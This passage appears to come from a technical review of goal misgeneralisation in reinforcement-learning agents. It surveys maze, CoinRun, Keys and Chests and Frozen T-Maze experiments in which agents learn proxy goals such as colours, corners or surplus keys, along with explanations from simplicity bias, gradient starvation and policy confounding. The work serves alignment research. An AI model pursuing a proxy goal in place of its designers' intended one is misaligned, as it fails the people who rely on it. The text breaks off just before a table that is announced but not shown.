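Colour has less influence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young. Twelve of their agents each trained on a single goal object, which was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes for each pair. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no training goal had.

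Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. To measure how much an agent valued a feature, they averaged the agent's scores for all objects with that feature.

On average, agents valued the shape of their training goal more than its colour, but this varied widely between objects. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. A predictive model fitted to all the study's agents gives each feature a strength: 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Black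 was also the colour of the walls, so it did little to help a network find the goal.

Brown and Young see the advantage of shape as an inductive bias of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and cite earlier work that found the same. But such networks don't prefer shape in general. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that when researchers combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection classified by texture in 57.1 to 82.8% of cases, depending on the architecture. People classified almost entirely by shape.

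The two maze studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Image the network receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Width of one maze square | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Network | IMPALA | NatureCNN |
| Training goals | Lines | Crosses, pluses, diamonds, rings |
| Colour of the goal | Mostly yellow or white | Red, blue or black |
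| Training runs per goal and setting | 100 or more | 1 |

Poor resolution may have hidden the line in the original maze, but it cannot explain the difference here, since the objects are of similar size. The difference could come from the networks, which were not the same in the two studies, and neither study tested the other's. It could also come from the objects. A thin line may be a weak shape cue for these networks, as the diamond is, in which case they would favour colour over a line but a cross over colour.

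The background could matter too. Brown and Young use black walls, so the open squares cannot be black. If they are white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as a dark cross in the green grid, and a network that has learned to find the cross there will recognise it in either colour. On a black background, a red line and a green line appear in different grids. These are all hypotheses, and testing them would require training both networks on both sets of objects and backgrounds, with many seeds for each combination.

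Repeated runs with different seeds are needed because a single run can mislead. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with the same network, environment and training method ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 in test success depending on the seed, though this was a difference in skill rather than in goal. Brown and Young reply that their many overlapping training pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages such as "shape over colour", but less so for the ranking of a particular shape.

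### Why one feature crowds out another

Most explanations of salience come from supervised learning, where a network learns to label examples. The broadest is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. An experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how strong this bias can be. The data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect.

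*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers have formalised this bias in several ways. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how easily each feature could be read from untrained networks. They generated images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, passed them through the networks, and tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

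When two features of the training images predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. This order held for both AlexNet and ResNet-50. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) also found that quite different architectures share an order of preference among equally useful cues.

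Gradient starvation is one possible reason why a network stops at the first feature it learns and ignores the rest, which an order of preference alone does not explain. Networks learn from their errors, and once one feature has removed most of them, few remain from which the network can learn other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

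A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a classifier adds up evidence from colour, $x_c$, and shape, $x_s$, each multiplied by a weight that it has to learn:

$$f=w_cx_c+w_sx_s,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

Both features always predict the right answer, but the colour signal is three times as strong, so $x_c=3$ and $x_s=1$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, each weight grows at a rate of $(1-p)$ times its signal, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer.

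Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5, and the weights grow at rates of 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for shape. By the time the total f reaches 5, colour contributes 4.5 of it and shape only 0.5. The classifier then gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and the growth rate of the shape weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007. If the two signals had been equally strong, shape would have contributed 2.5. On a picture in which colour and shape disagree, the total is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the classifier gives the label indicated by colour a probability of about 98%.

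In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this for very wide networks trained with cross-entropy. When the learning of two features is linked, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, other standard ways of preventing overfitting and a different optimiser did not change this. A penalty on large outputs did help, by keeping the network from becoming so confident from one feature alone that it stops learning the other.

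Something similar to gradient starvation could happen in reinforcement learning, even though it does not use labels. Once a PPO agent reliably reaches the yellow line by its colour, its actions rarely turn out better or worse than expected, so it gets little training signal for learning the line's shape. This is an analogy, because neither maze study measured the gradients. Brown and Young call their results consistent with gradient starvation, but they base this on how agents behave after training on two goals in turn.

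### Predictivity and availability

If a weaker feature predicts the label better than a stronger one, training on the remaining errors should eventually lead the network to use the weaker feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested how far this holds in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made some features more available by amplifying them and others less available by passing them through layers of random transformations.

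Their main measure is how much more a network relies on the easier feature, the shortcut, than the statistically best classifier would. They compare against that classifier because even it makes some use of a less predictive feature. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. If the shortcut was strong enough, networks could prefer it to the more predictive core feature.

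Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. The linear classifier in the numerical example neglected shape because colour was never wrong there and the errors disappeared during training. A feature that is wrong 10% of the time keeps producing errors, and a linear model can use them to correct how much it relies on each feature. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer stayed biased despite these errors.

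Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in generated images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as they enlarged it, and with a large enough circle it did so even when the square was the better predictor. An object's size in an image can therefore affect what a network learns about it. The six copies of the dish's grid in Cheese on a Dish had the same kind of effect, since copying a feature is one way Hermann and colleagues amplify it.

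Availability depends on the network as well as the image. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, both of which predict the label. Networks with the standard activation function, ReLU, relied mostly on the digit. Changing the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input, was enough to shift this reliance towards either half of the picture. With enough training, however, the network still came to rely mainly on the simple features.

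More data can also change which feature a network relies on, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which includes the description of the rule itself. A complex rule takes longer to describe but may leave fewer mistakes to record. With little data, the simple shortcut gives the shorter total description. As the data grow, the complex rule saves more by reducing mistakes, and eventually its total description becomes shorter. More data can therefore do harm if the complex feature is the unreliable one.

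This account implies that training on more mazes would not have led the agent to favour the yellow line's shape over its colour. Both features identified the goal in every training maze, so a rule based on shape would never have performed better than one based on colour.

Few recent studies have tested these ideas in reinforcement learning. Besides Brown and Young's maze experiments, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents on prompts in which a superficial cue correlated with the need for a particular tool. The agents learned to rely on the cue more readily when its meaning matched the tool, and this shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. Salience for these agents therefore depended partly on meaning, which has no counterpart in a maze of coloured shapes.

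### Learning two possible rewards

If the network's bias selects the wrong feature, it should be possible to change the goal by changing the learner but not the rewarded levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps without receiving any reward.

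An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training images and produced two hypotheses about what earns the reward. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person can then choose the right hypothesis by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

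The researchers compared four policies on 50,000 unseen levels with the coin in random places:

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person has chosen the coin | 71.70% |

The small gap between the first two rows is further evidence that the ordinary agent was not looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the ordinary agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent, by contrast, turned back for a coin it had passed. The rewarded levels therefore contained enough information for an algorithm to learn about the coin, provided it was designed to look for a second explanation of the reward.

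The person's choice between two images tells the agent which goal its designers want, so the paper's description of the method as using no new reward information is true only of the numerical reward. The version that averages the hypotheses doesn't need this choice, but it gets the coin less often. Both versions need images from the new levels and further training in those levels, so either someone has to know in advance what kind of change to expect, or the agent has to encounter the change before it matters.

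ACE is proprietary, which also makes it hard to tell why the method works. Related published methods train several predictors at once and penalise them for relying on the same features. Even the best ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper does not report how many of those failures were deaths rather than cases of ignoring the coin.

### How much could be known before training

Hermann and Lampinen's procedure would be easy to apply to the maze agents. One could pass maze images through an untrained IMPALA network and an untrained NatureCNN, measure how easily a linear classifier can read colour and shape from each, and predict which feature the trained agents will follow. Neither maze study did this. Brown and Young's feature strengths help predict how other agents with the same network will behave, but they come from agents that have already been trained.

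Such a prediction would probably work best when one feature is much easier than the other. Hermann and Lampinen found that easy features lead to more similar representations across training runs than hard ones. The red and green grids are about equally easy because yellow is equally bright in both, so almost nothing favors one over the other. A researcher could have predicted that agents would split roughly evenly between red and green lines, but not which color a particular agent would prefer.

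It is unclear how much of the remaining variation is chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used each seed to set both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on, and did not vary the two separately. Measuring each untrained network might predict its later preference if the initial weights decide the outcome, but would not be enough if the order of the mazes does.

Rare outcomes are even harder to anticipate. If one agent in 500 learns an unusual goal, a researcher would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible when a run takes 40 minutes, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could afford to train that many of the largest models.

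## Simpler or more frequently reached substitute goals

The yellow-line mazes tested which feature of an object a network uses to recognise its goal. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand end are different places to go. A network could detect both and still learn to run to the end because that is the easier goal.

A proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal for any of three reasons. It may be simpler to act on, as Koch and colleagues suspected of "move right" in CoinRun. The agent may reach it more often than the reward, and so have more chances to learn about it. Or it may be a useful step towards the reward, as collecting a key is towards opening a chest. Most examples of goal misgeneralization fit more than one of these explanations.

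### Keys and Chests

Koch and colleagues adapted the Procgen maze game Heist to build Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent picks up keys and opens chests by reaching them. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes have twice as many keys as chests.

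In training, every key is worth collecting because there is always a chest left to open. In the test mazes half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

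All three explanations fit this behaviour. "Pick up every key" is simpler than the intended policy, which has to compare the number of keys held with the number of chests left. The agent also needs keys to get the reward, and Koch and colleagues list the game as their example of an instrumental goal. The 2022 version of their paper adds that the agent may have learned to collect keys because they are less sparse than opened chests.

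An agent reaches keys at least as often as rewards, because it cannot open more chests than it has collected keys. But in a training maze with four keys and eight chests, a skilled agent collects four keys and opens four chests, so it reaches both equally often. The gap is widest early in training, when the agent finds keys by chance but seldom goes on to reach a chest.

The agent earns nothing for a key, so it is also unclear why frequency alone should matter. One possible explanation is the estimate of future reward that PPO learns alongside the policy. Suppose a chest pays 1 and the agent usually opens one 100 steps after finding a key. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the key is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, when the agent picks it up. Once the estimate reflects this, finding a key raises the estimated reward, and PPO makes the actions that led to the key more probable. The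 estimate is correct for every key in training, but the agent never trained on surplus keys like those in the test mazes, which are worth nothing.

On this account, frequent keys raise the estimate only because keys lead to chests, so density and usefulness are both needed. An object the agent met just as often, but which had no connection with chests, would not raise the estimate.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a more lopsided version of the game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Under ordinary training, the habit persisted until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels, but this result does not show which of the three explanations accounts for the habit.

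### Shields after the monsters have gone

A game by Shah and colleagues gives some evidence that density is not a necessary cause. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent should therefore concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

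The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy all of them later. In testing, the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random.

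These differences are unlikely to be due to chance or too little training. Each setting had ten seeds and at least 3 billion steps per run, by which time performance had levelled off. The researchers dropped the best and worst seed from each setting and averaged the other eight.

Apples and shields start out equally common, and the agent receives reward as soon as it reaches an apple, so the true reward was not sparse. The agents trained on short episodes received reward for apples and never for shields. They could still form a habit of collecting shields because shields were useful throughout almost all of their training.

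The result doesn't separate the effect of usefulness from that of simplicity, since "always prefer shields" has one fewer condition than "prefer shields while there are monsters". The experiment varied only how much time the agents spent without monsters, much as the CoinRun sweep varied how often the coin moved. The agents trained on short episodes also learned a compromise, collecting somewhat too many shields but not ignoring the apples.

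### Rewards that suit a short life

The density hypothesis has an older source in research on where rewards come from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto point out that the theory of reinforcement learning takes its inspiration from reward in animals but leaves the source of the reward unspecified. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that evolution supplies it. An animal learns from an internal reward, and evolution favours whichever internal reward leads to the most success across the environments the animal might face:

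$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{fitness of an agent that learns from } r\big]$$

If an animal could learn forever, fitness would work as well as any other reward. An animal with limited experience may do better with a different one. Suppose it finds a key in one trial out of ten, and then reaches a chest one time in ten. If only chests are rewarding, each trial has a 1% chance of reward, and an animal that lives for 50 trials has a 39% chance of ever getting one. If keys are rewarding too, that chance rises to over 99%. The animal can then learn early in life to find keys reliably, which gives it many more chances to reach a chest. An animal that likes keys for their own sake may therefore open more chests than one that cares only about chests.

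The argument explains why a process that chooses rewards for short-lived learners might choose a dense substitute. Keys and Chests has no such process, since the researchers fixed the reward and PPO trained the agent on it throughout. Something inside the training would have to act as the substitute reward, and the obvious candidate is the estimate of future reward. Without evidence that the estimate does this, the argument shows that a dense substitute would be useful but not that PPO produces one.

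### The comparison with human evolution

The same gap weakens Koch and colleagues' comparison with human evolution. They liken learned proxies to the human taste for high-calorie food, which helped people reproduce in the ancestral environment but now often leads to obesity.

Evolution, however, selects genes, which build a brain that learns from pleasure and pain and gets no direct signal of reproductive fitness. PPO updates the CoinRun agent's network using the true reward, which the agent receives every time it touches the coin. A closer human parallel would be a person whose brain changed directly in response to their number of surviving descendants. Nobody knows whether such a person would still come to love food for its own sake.

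Evolution resembles the process Singh and colleagues describe, in which a designer tries out many internal rewards and keeps the ones whose learners do best. Training a single agent on a fixed reward is more like what happens within one lifetime. Koch and colleagues call evolution "very different" from the gradient descent that trains networks, and use it only to illustrate that proxies are common.

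The comparison with human evolution also can't be used to choose between the three explanations, because the human taste for sweet food fits all of them. Sweetness is easy to detect, people eat several times a day, and eating is a step towards having children. Human evolution happened only once, so nobody can rerun it with rarer food to see whether people would have come to value something else.

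### Measuring how simple a policy is

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which goal the agent learned. They apply singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour.

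Their measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. A trained network has nearby weight settings whose regret is within a small margin ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of all such settings shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. A low λ means the weights can vary a good deal without making the policy much worse, so the policy counts as simple.

The theory describes an idealised learner that spreads its belief over weight settings and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

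$$F_n\approx nG+\lambda\log n$$

where G is the policy's average regret. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and lose later. If policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has less regret, the learner switches at a number of episodes n* given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}$$

Elliott and colleagues tested this account in an empty version of Cheese in the Corner with 11 by 11 open squares. They trained networks with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. In their main setting, the cheese was on a random square in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agents passed through distinct stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was, then headed for the corner by a route that passed through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight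 to the cheese.

Over 25 training runs, λ averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first stage, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose, as the researchers had predicted. The policy that requires the fewest decisions, "move up and left", also had by far the lowest λ, which supports the idea that it is simple for a network as well as simple to describe in English.

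This theory addresses which of the acceptable policies training will favour, a question that the theorems about rare distinguishing levels left out. Suppose going to the corner instead of the cheese lowers the return by 0.5 in distinguishing levels and has no effect elsewhere. If those levels make up 10% of training, the difference in average regret is 0.05. With λ at 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the cheese policy, the idealised learner switches to the cheese after about 43,000 episodes. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, it needs about 540,000. If there are none, the difference in regret is zero and the learner prefers the simpler policy however long it trains. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training likewise helped less as distinguishing levels became rarer.

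These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has established how closely the idealised learner resembles a network trained by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call this an open challenge. They also estimated λ in only one very simple game, where the cheese was at a random square in 40 to 70% of episodes. Agents in that game went for the corner before they learned the right goal, so the wrong goal would have lasted only if training had stopped early. They say that goal misgeneralization is "arguably" an example of their theory, which is a fair description of the evidence.

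λ depends on how the network represents a policy as well as on the policy's behaviour. In the third stage, λ gradually fell while the policy stayed almost the same, as training produced simpler representations of it. The complexity of "go to the cheese" can therefore vary even within one network architecture.

The measurements come from already trained policies, but they could still support predictions. One could measure λ for a corner-seeking and a cheese-seeking policy in one set of runs, then use the difference to predict when policies in a new set with rarer distinguishing levels will switch goals. Repeating this in Cheese on a Dish might show whether the corner is the more persistent proxy because it is simpler to pursue.

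### Whether larger networks fail less often

Koch and colleagues' conjecture that larger networks need a proxy less applies only when the true reward is hard to predict. CoinRun is therefore a poor test of this, since a coin is easy to recognise and even a fairly small network could predict the reward from it.

None of the experiments on Keys and Chests, CoinRun or the monster game compared networks of different sizes, and Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work. One of their examples shows that size alone does not prevent goal misgeneralization. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then computed an answer. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" This example involved no reinforcement learning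 and no smaller model for comparison, so it does not refute the conjecture.

In supervised learning, Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on an easy shortcut, which is the closest evidence from that field and counts against the conjecture. However, depth is only one kind of size, and their simple and complex features were both visible in the input, whereas the conjecture concerns a reward that a small network cannot predict.

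Greater capacity could also make the consequences of a wrong goal worse without changing the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this argument about better world models. A study of network size should therefore measure separately how often agents learn the wrong goal and how much reward they lose when they do. It should also compare networks at equal training reward, because larger networks may learn faster and so get closer to the best policy in the same number of steps.

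### Changing density and nothing else

Testing the density hypothesis requires varying how often the agent meets the proxy, relative to the reward, while keeping the link between the two the same. Neither version of Keys and Chests did this, because adding keys changes whether each key is useful, and splitting every key into several pieces makes the task longer.

It may be easier to change how the chests give reward. Every chest could give 1 in one condition, and 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing in the other. The mazes, the best policy and the average value of a key would be the same in both, but rewards would be ten times rarer in the second. If reward density matters, agents trained in the second condition should collect more surplus keys in the test mazes.

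The rarer payments also make the reward noisier, with a variance of 9 per chest. A third condition can control for this by paying either 4 or −2 with equal probability, which keeps the same average and variance but pays at every chest. If agents from the second and third conditions collect equally many surplus keys, and more than agents from the first, the cause is noise and not density.

A further condition could test the effect of the keys' usefulness by letting chests open without keys and replacing each key with a worthless token. The agent would see tokens as often as it had seen keys, so any difference in how readily it collects them would have to come from the keys' use in opening chests.

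## Correlations created by the agent's own behaviour

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, researchers built the misleading correlation into the training levels. An agent can also create such a correlation by its own behaviour. Early in training, it tries many actions and reaches many different situations. As its policy improves, it repeats a few successful routes, and whatever accompanies those routes starts to predict the reward. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

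An agent's own behaviour can create correlations, as in the example of an imaginary office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked. The robot sets off for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper. It could always have reached the coffee machine through that room, but it never did, so being in the room became a sign that someone wanted copies.

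### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a small maze. The agent observes a green or purple signal in the starting cell, then has to walk to the right and reach the goal of the same colour. That goal gives a reward of 1, and the other gives −1. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, so the agent should take a shortest path. It observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start. The network receives a stack of recent observations, so it can still use the signal later.

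An agent that wanders around the maze has to remember the signal until the end. But if the agent always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location reveals what the signal was for as long as the two paths stay separate, so it does not need to remember the signal during that time.

In the test maze, a patch of ice pushes the agent between the upper and lower paths. The agent could have made the same crossing in the original maze by moving up or down twice, so the ice only takes it to places it could have reached in training. Agents trained with PPO did well in the original maze, but they could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping on the ice.

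To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, the researchers switched it from green to purple in the stack of observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agents had learned to use the signal late in the maze and then stopped using it. Their return in the icy maze also rose at first and fell once they had settled on their paths. The reverse happened in Cheese in the Corner, where agents went for the corner first and learned to go for the cheese later.

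An agent can lose a working rule because losing it barely lowers the agent's average return. The wrong goal gives 2 less reward than the right one, so if the agent strays onto the other path in one episode out of 1,000, forgetting the signal lowers its average return by only about 0.002. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the signal because it trains repeatedly on the same trajectories, none of which require the signal.

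### What is enough for one policy

The maze also illustrates what it means for a network to ignore too much. Suau and colleagues define a state as everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a state representation Φ as a selection of those variables. A representation is Markov if, in every state and for every action, the selected variables determine the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest such representation is the initial signal and the current location, $(x_0, l_t)$.

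A representation is π-Markov if it meets the same conditions for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Under the policy that goes up after green and down after purple, the location $l_t$ is sufficient from the first step onwards. For a policy that never moves, a representation with no variables would be sufficient.

To distinguish causes from mere correlations, the researchers use the do-operator, which stands for setting a variable by hand. Policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

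$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if there is a similar difference in the probabilities of the next state. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns 1. If someone lifts the agent out of the maze and sets it down at the green goal, it earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy makes one of the generally necessary variables unnecessary, the smaller representation is confounded in this sense.

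An agent's habits can also make an irrelevant variable useful for choosing actions. If an agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, it can choose every move from the elapsed time alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which video game agents relied on the game timer or on background clouds that changed as the agent progressed.

These definitions imply that a network can do well with the smaller representation, but not that the network will learn that representation. Once the agent has a fixed habit, a network that uses the signal and one that ignores it fit the training data equally well. The habit therefore creates underspecification, and inductive bias or forgetting has to explain whether the network uses the signal.

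### Exploration and stored experience

If narrow experience is the cause, broader experience should prevent the failure. Suau and colleagues tested this by comparing PPO with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. PPO is on-policy, so it trains only on data from its current policy. DQN is off-policy and trains on a replay buffer of past experience, much of it from earlier policies.

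The experiments used the Frozen T-Maze and two other small mazes. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other, but its current observation does not show whether it has the key. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent observes its row and column, and its usual route stays in the top row. In the test, it is forced into the bottom row.

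In all three mazes, PPO's return in the test version rose and then fell, while DQN did as well as possible in both versions. But DQN failed in the icy maze when its buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000. DQN's exploration rate, the share of actions it takes at random, fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, so the small buffer contained no exploratory actions after step 30,000, while the large one kept some until step 120,000. A large buffer may therefore only delay the problem. DQN succeeded with the small buffer when its exploration rate stayed at 0.1 or above.

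For PPO, the researchers replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. A calculation in Suau (2025), *Breaking Habits*, for a slightly different version of Key2Door, may explain why. Training always starts the agent near the key, so even an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2% of the times it is next to the door. An agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the times. Random moves rarely break a correlation that depends on where the agent starts, but starting some episodes near the door would break it.

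Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, use varied starting points in this way. In their example, the agent must reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, the colour perfectly predicts the right move. If it also visits the other arms in each level, it has to make different moves against the same background, and the correlation disappears. Their method, Explore-Go, therefore begins every training episode with a period of pure exploration, then trains the agent from wherever it ends up.

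Explore-Go improved performance on unfamiliar levels in several benchmarks, with both on-policy and off-policy methods. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), found that the method helped in only some environments, perhaps because the exploration was too limited to reach interesting new starting points. Exploration also uses up experience that the agent could have used to practise the task, and it can be dangerous in safety-critical settings.

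Adding more varied data can also make the network's estimates of future reward less accurate. This happened when Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's buffer in a game with four connected rooms, although performance on new levels improved slightly. Wrong estimates can introduce new spurious correlations, because the network learns to associate its observations with the wrong values. *Deep SPI* (2025) describes a related problem in agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. The model can be unreliable where the data-gathering policy seldom went, so a plan that looks good in the model may lead the agent into states where every action is penalised.

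None of these methods can help if the correlation holds throughout the training levels. In basic CoinRun, the coin is always next to the wall, so even exhaustive exploration would never find them apart.

### Robots that take over from strangers

The mazes above are tiny, and Suau and colleagues say their paper does not cover how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) provide some evidence, in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, that agents depend on their usual trajectories in larger tasks. They trained agents to move simulated robots without falling over, then let one agent run for a while before handing control to another trained separately on the same robot. The second agent started from a posture that a competent agent had just been handling well.

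The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a fall when agents continued from their own states and when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. SAC is an off-policy method that also rewards varied actions.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
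| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The four-legged Ant is hard to knock over, which probably explains its low figures. The other robots fell less often when trained with SAC than with PPO, but they still fell often, so off-policy training alone does not solve the problem. Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed from agent to agent. They reduced falls among SAC agents by more than two thirds in most settings by sometimes restarting training from states the agent had reached earlier.

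Suau and colleagues interpret these falls as a simple form of policy confounding, since an agent with a fixed gait might rely on features that occur only with that gait. But the agent may never have learned to recover from other postures, and that would explain the falls without a misleading correlation. The experiment shows how narrow an agent's experience can be, but not which features its network uses. The falls are capability failures, because no robot pursued a different goal after the handover.

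### How the advantage function may help

*Breaking Habits* proposes that the score training gives to each action also influences whether an agent keeps using the signal. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the probability of an action in proportion to this score. One possible score is Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. Most implementations instead use the advantage, which is Q minus the state's average value V.

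Suppose the network ignores whether the agent has the key. Its estimate V must then be the same with and without the key, an average weighted by how often each case occurs. If Q comes from the rewards that actually followed, it still differs between the two cases. Suau proves that the advantage is then

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

where P is the share of this state and action among all those with the same representation, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the rest. The more common a combination becomes, the closer its advantage is to zero.

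For example, if an agent next to the door moves left or right with equal probability and has the key 83.2% of the time, moving right with the key accounts for 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of its moves there. That move has a value of 1 and the others average about 0.477, so its advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477), or about 0.305. The next table shows what happens as the policy improves.

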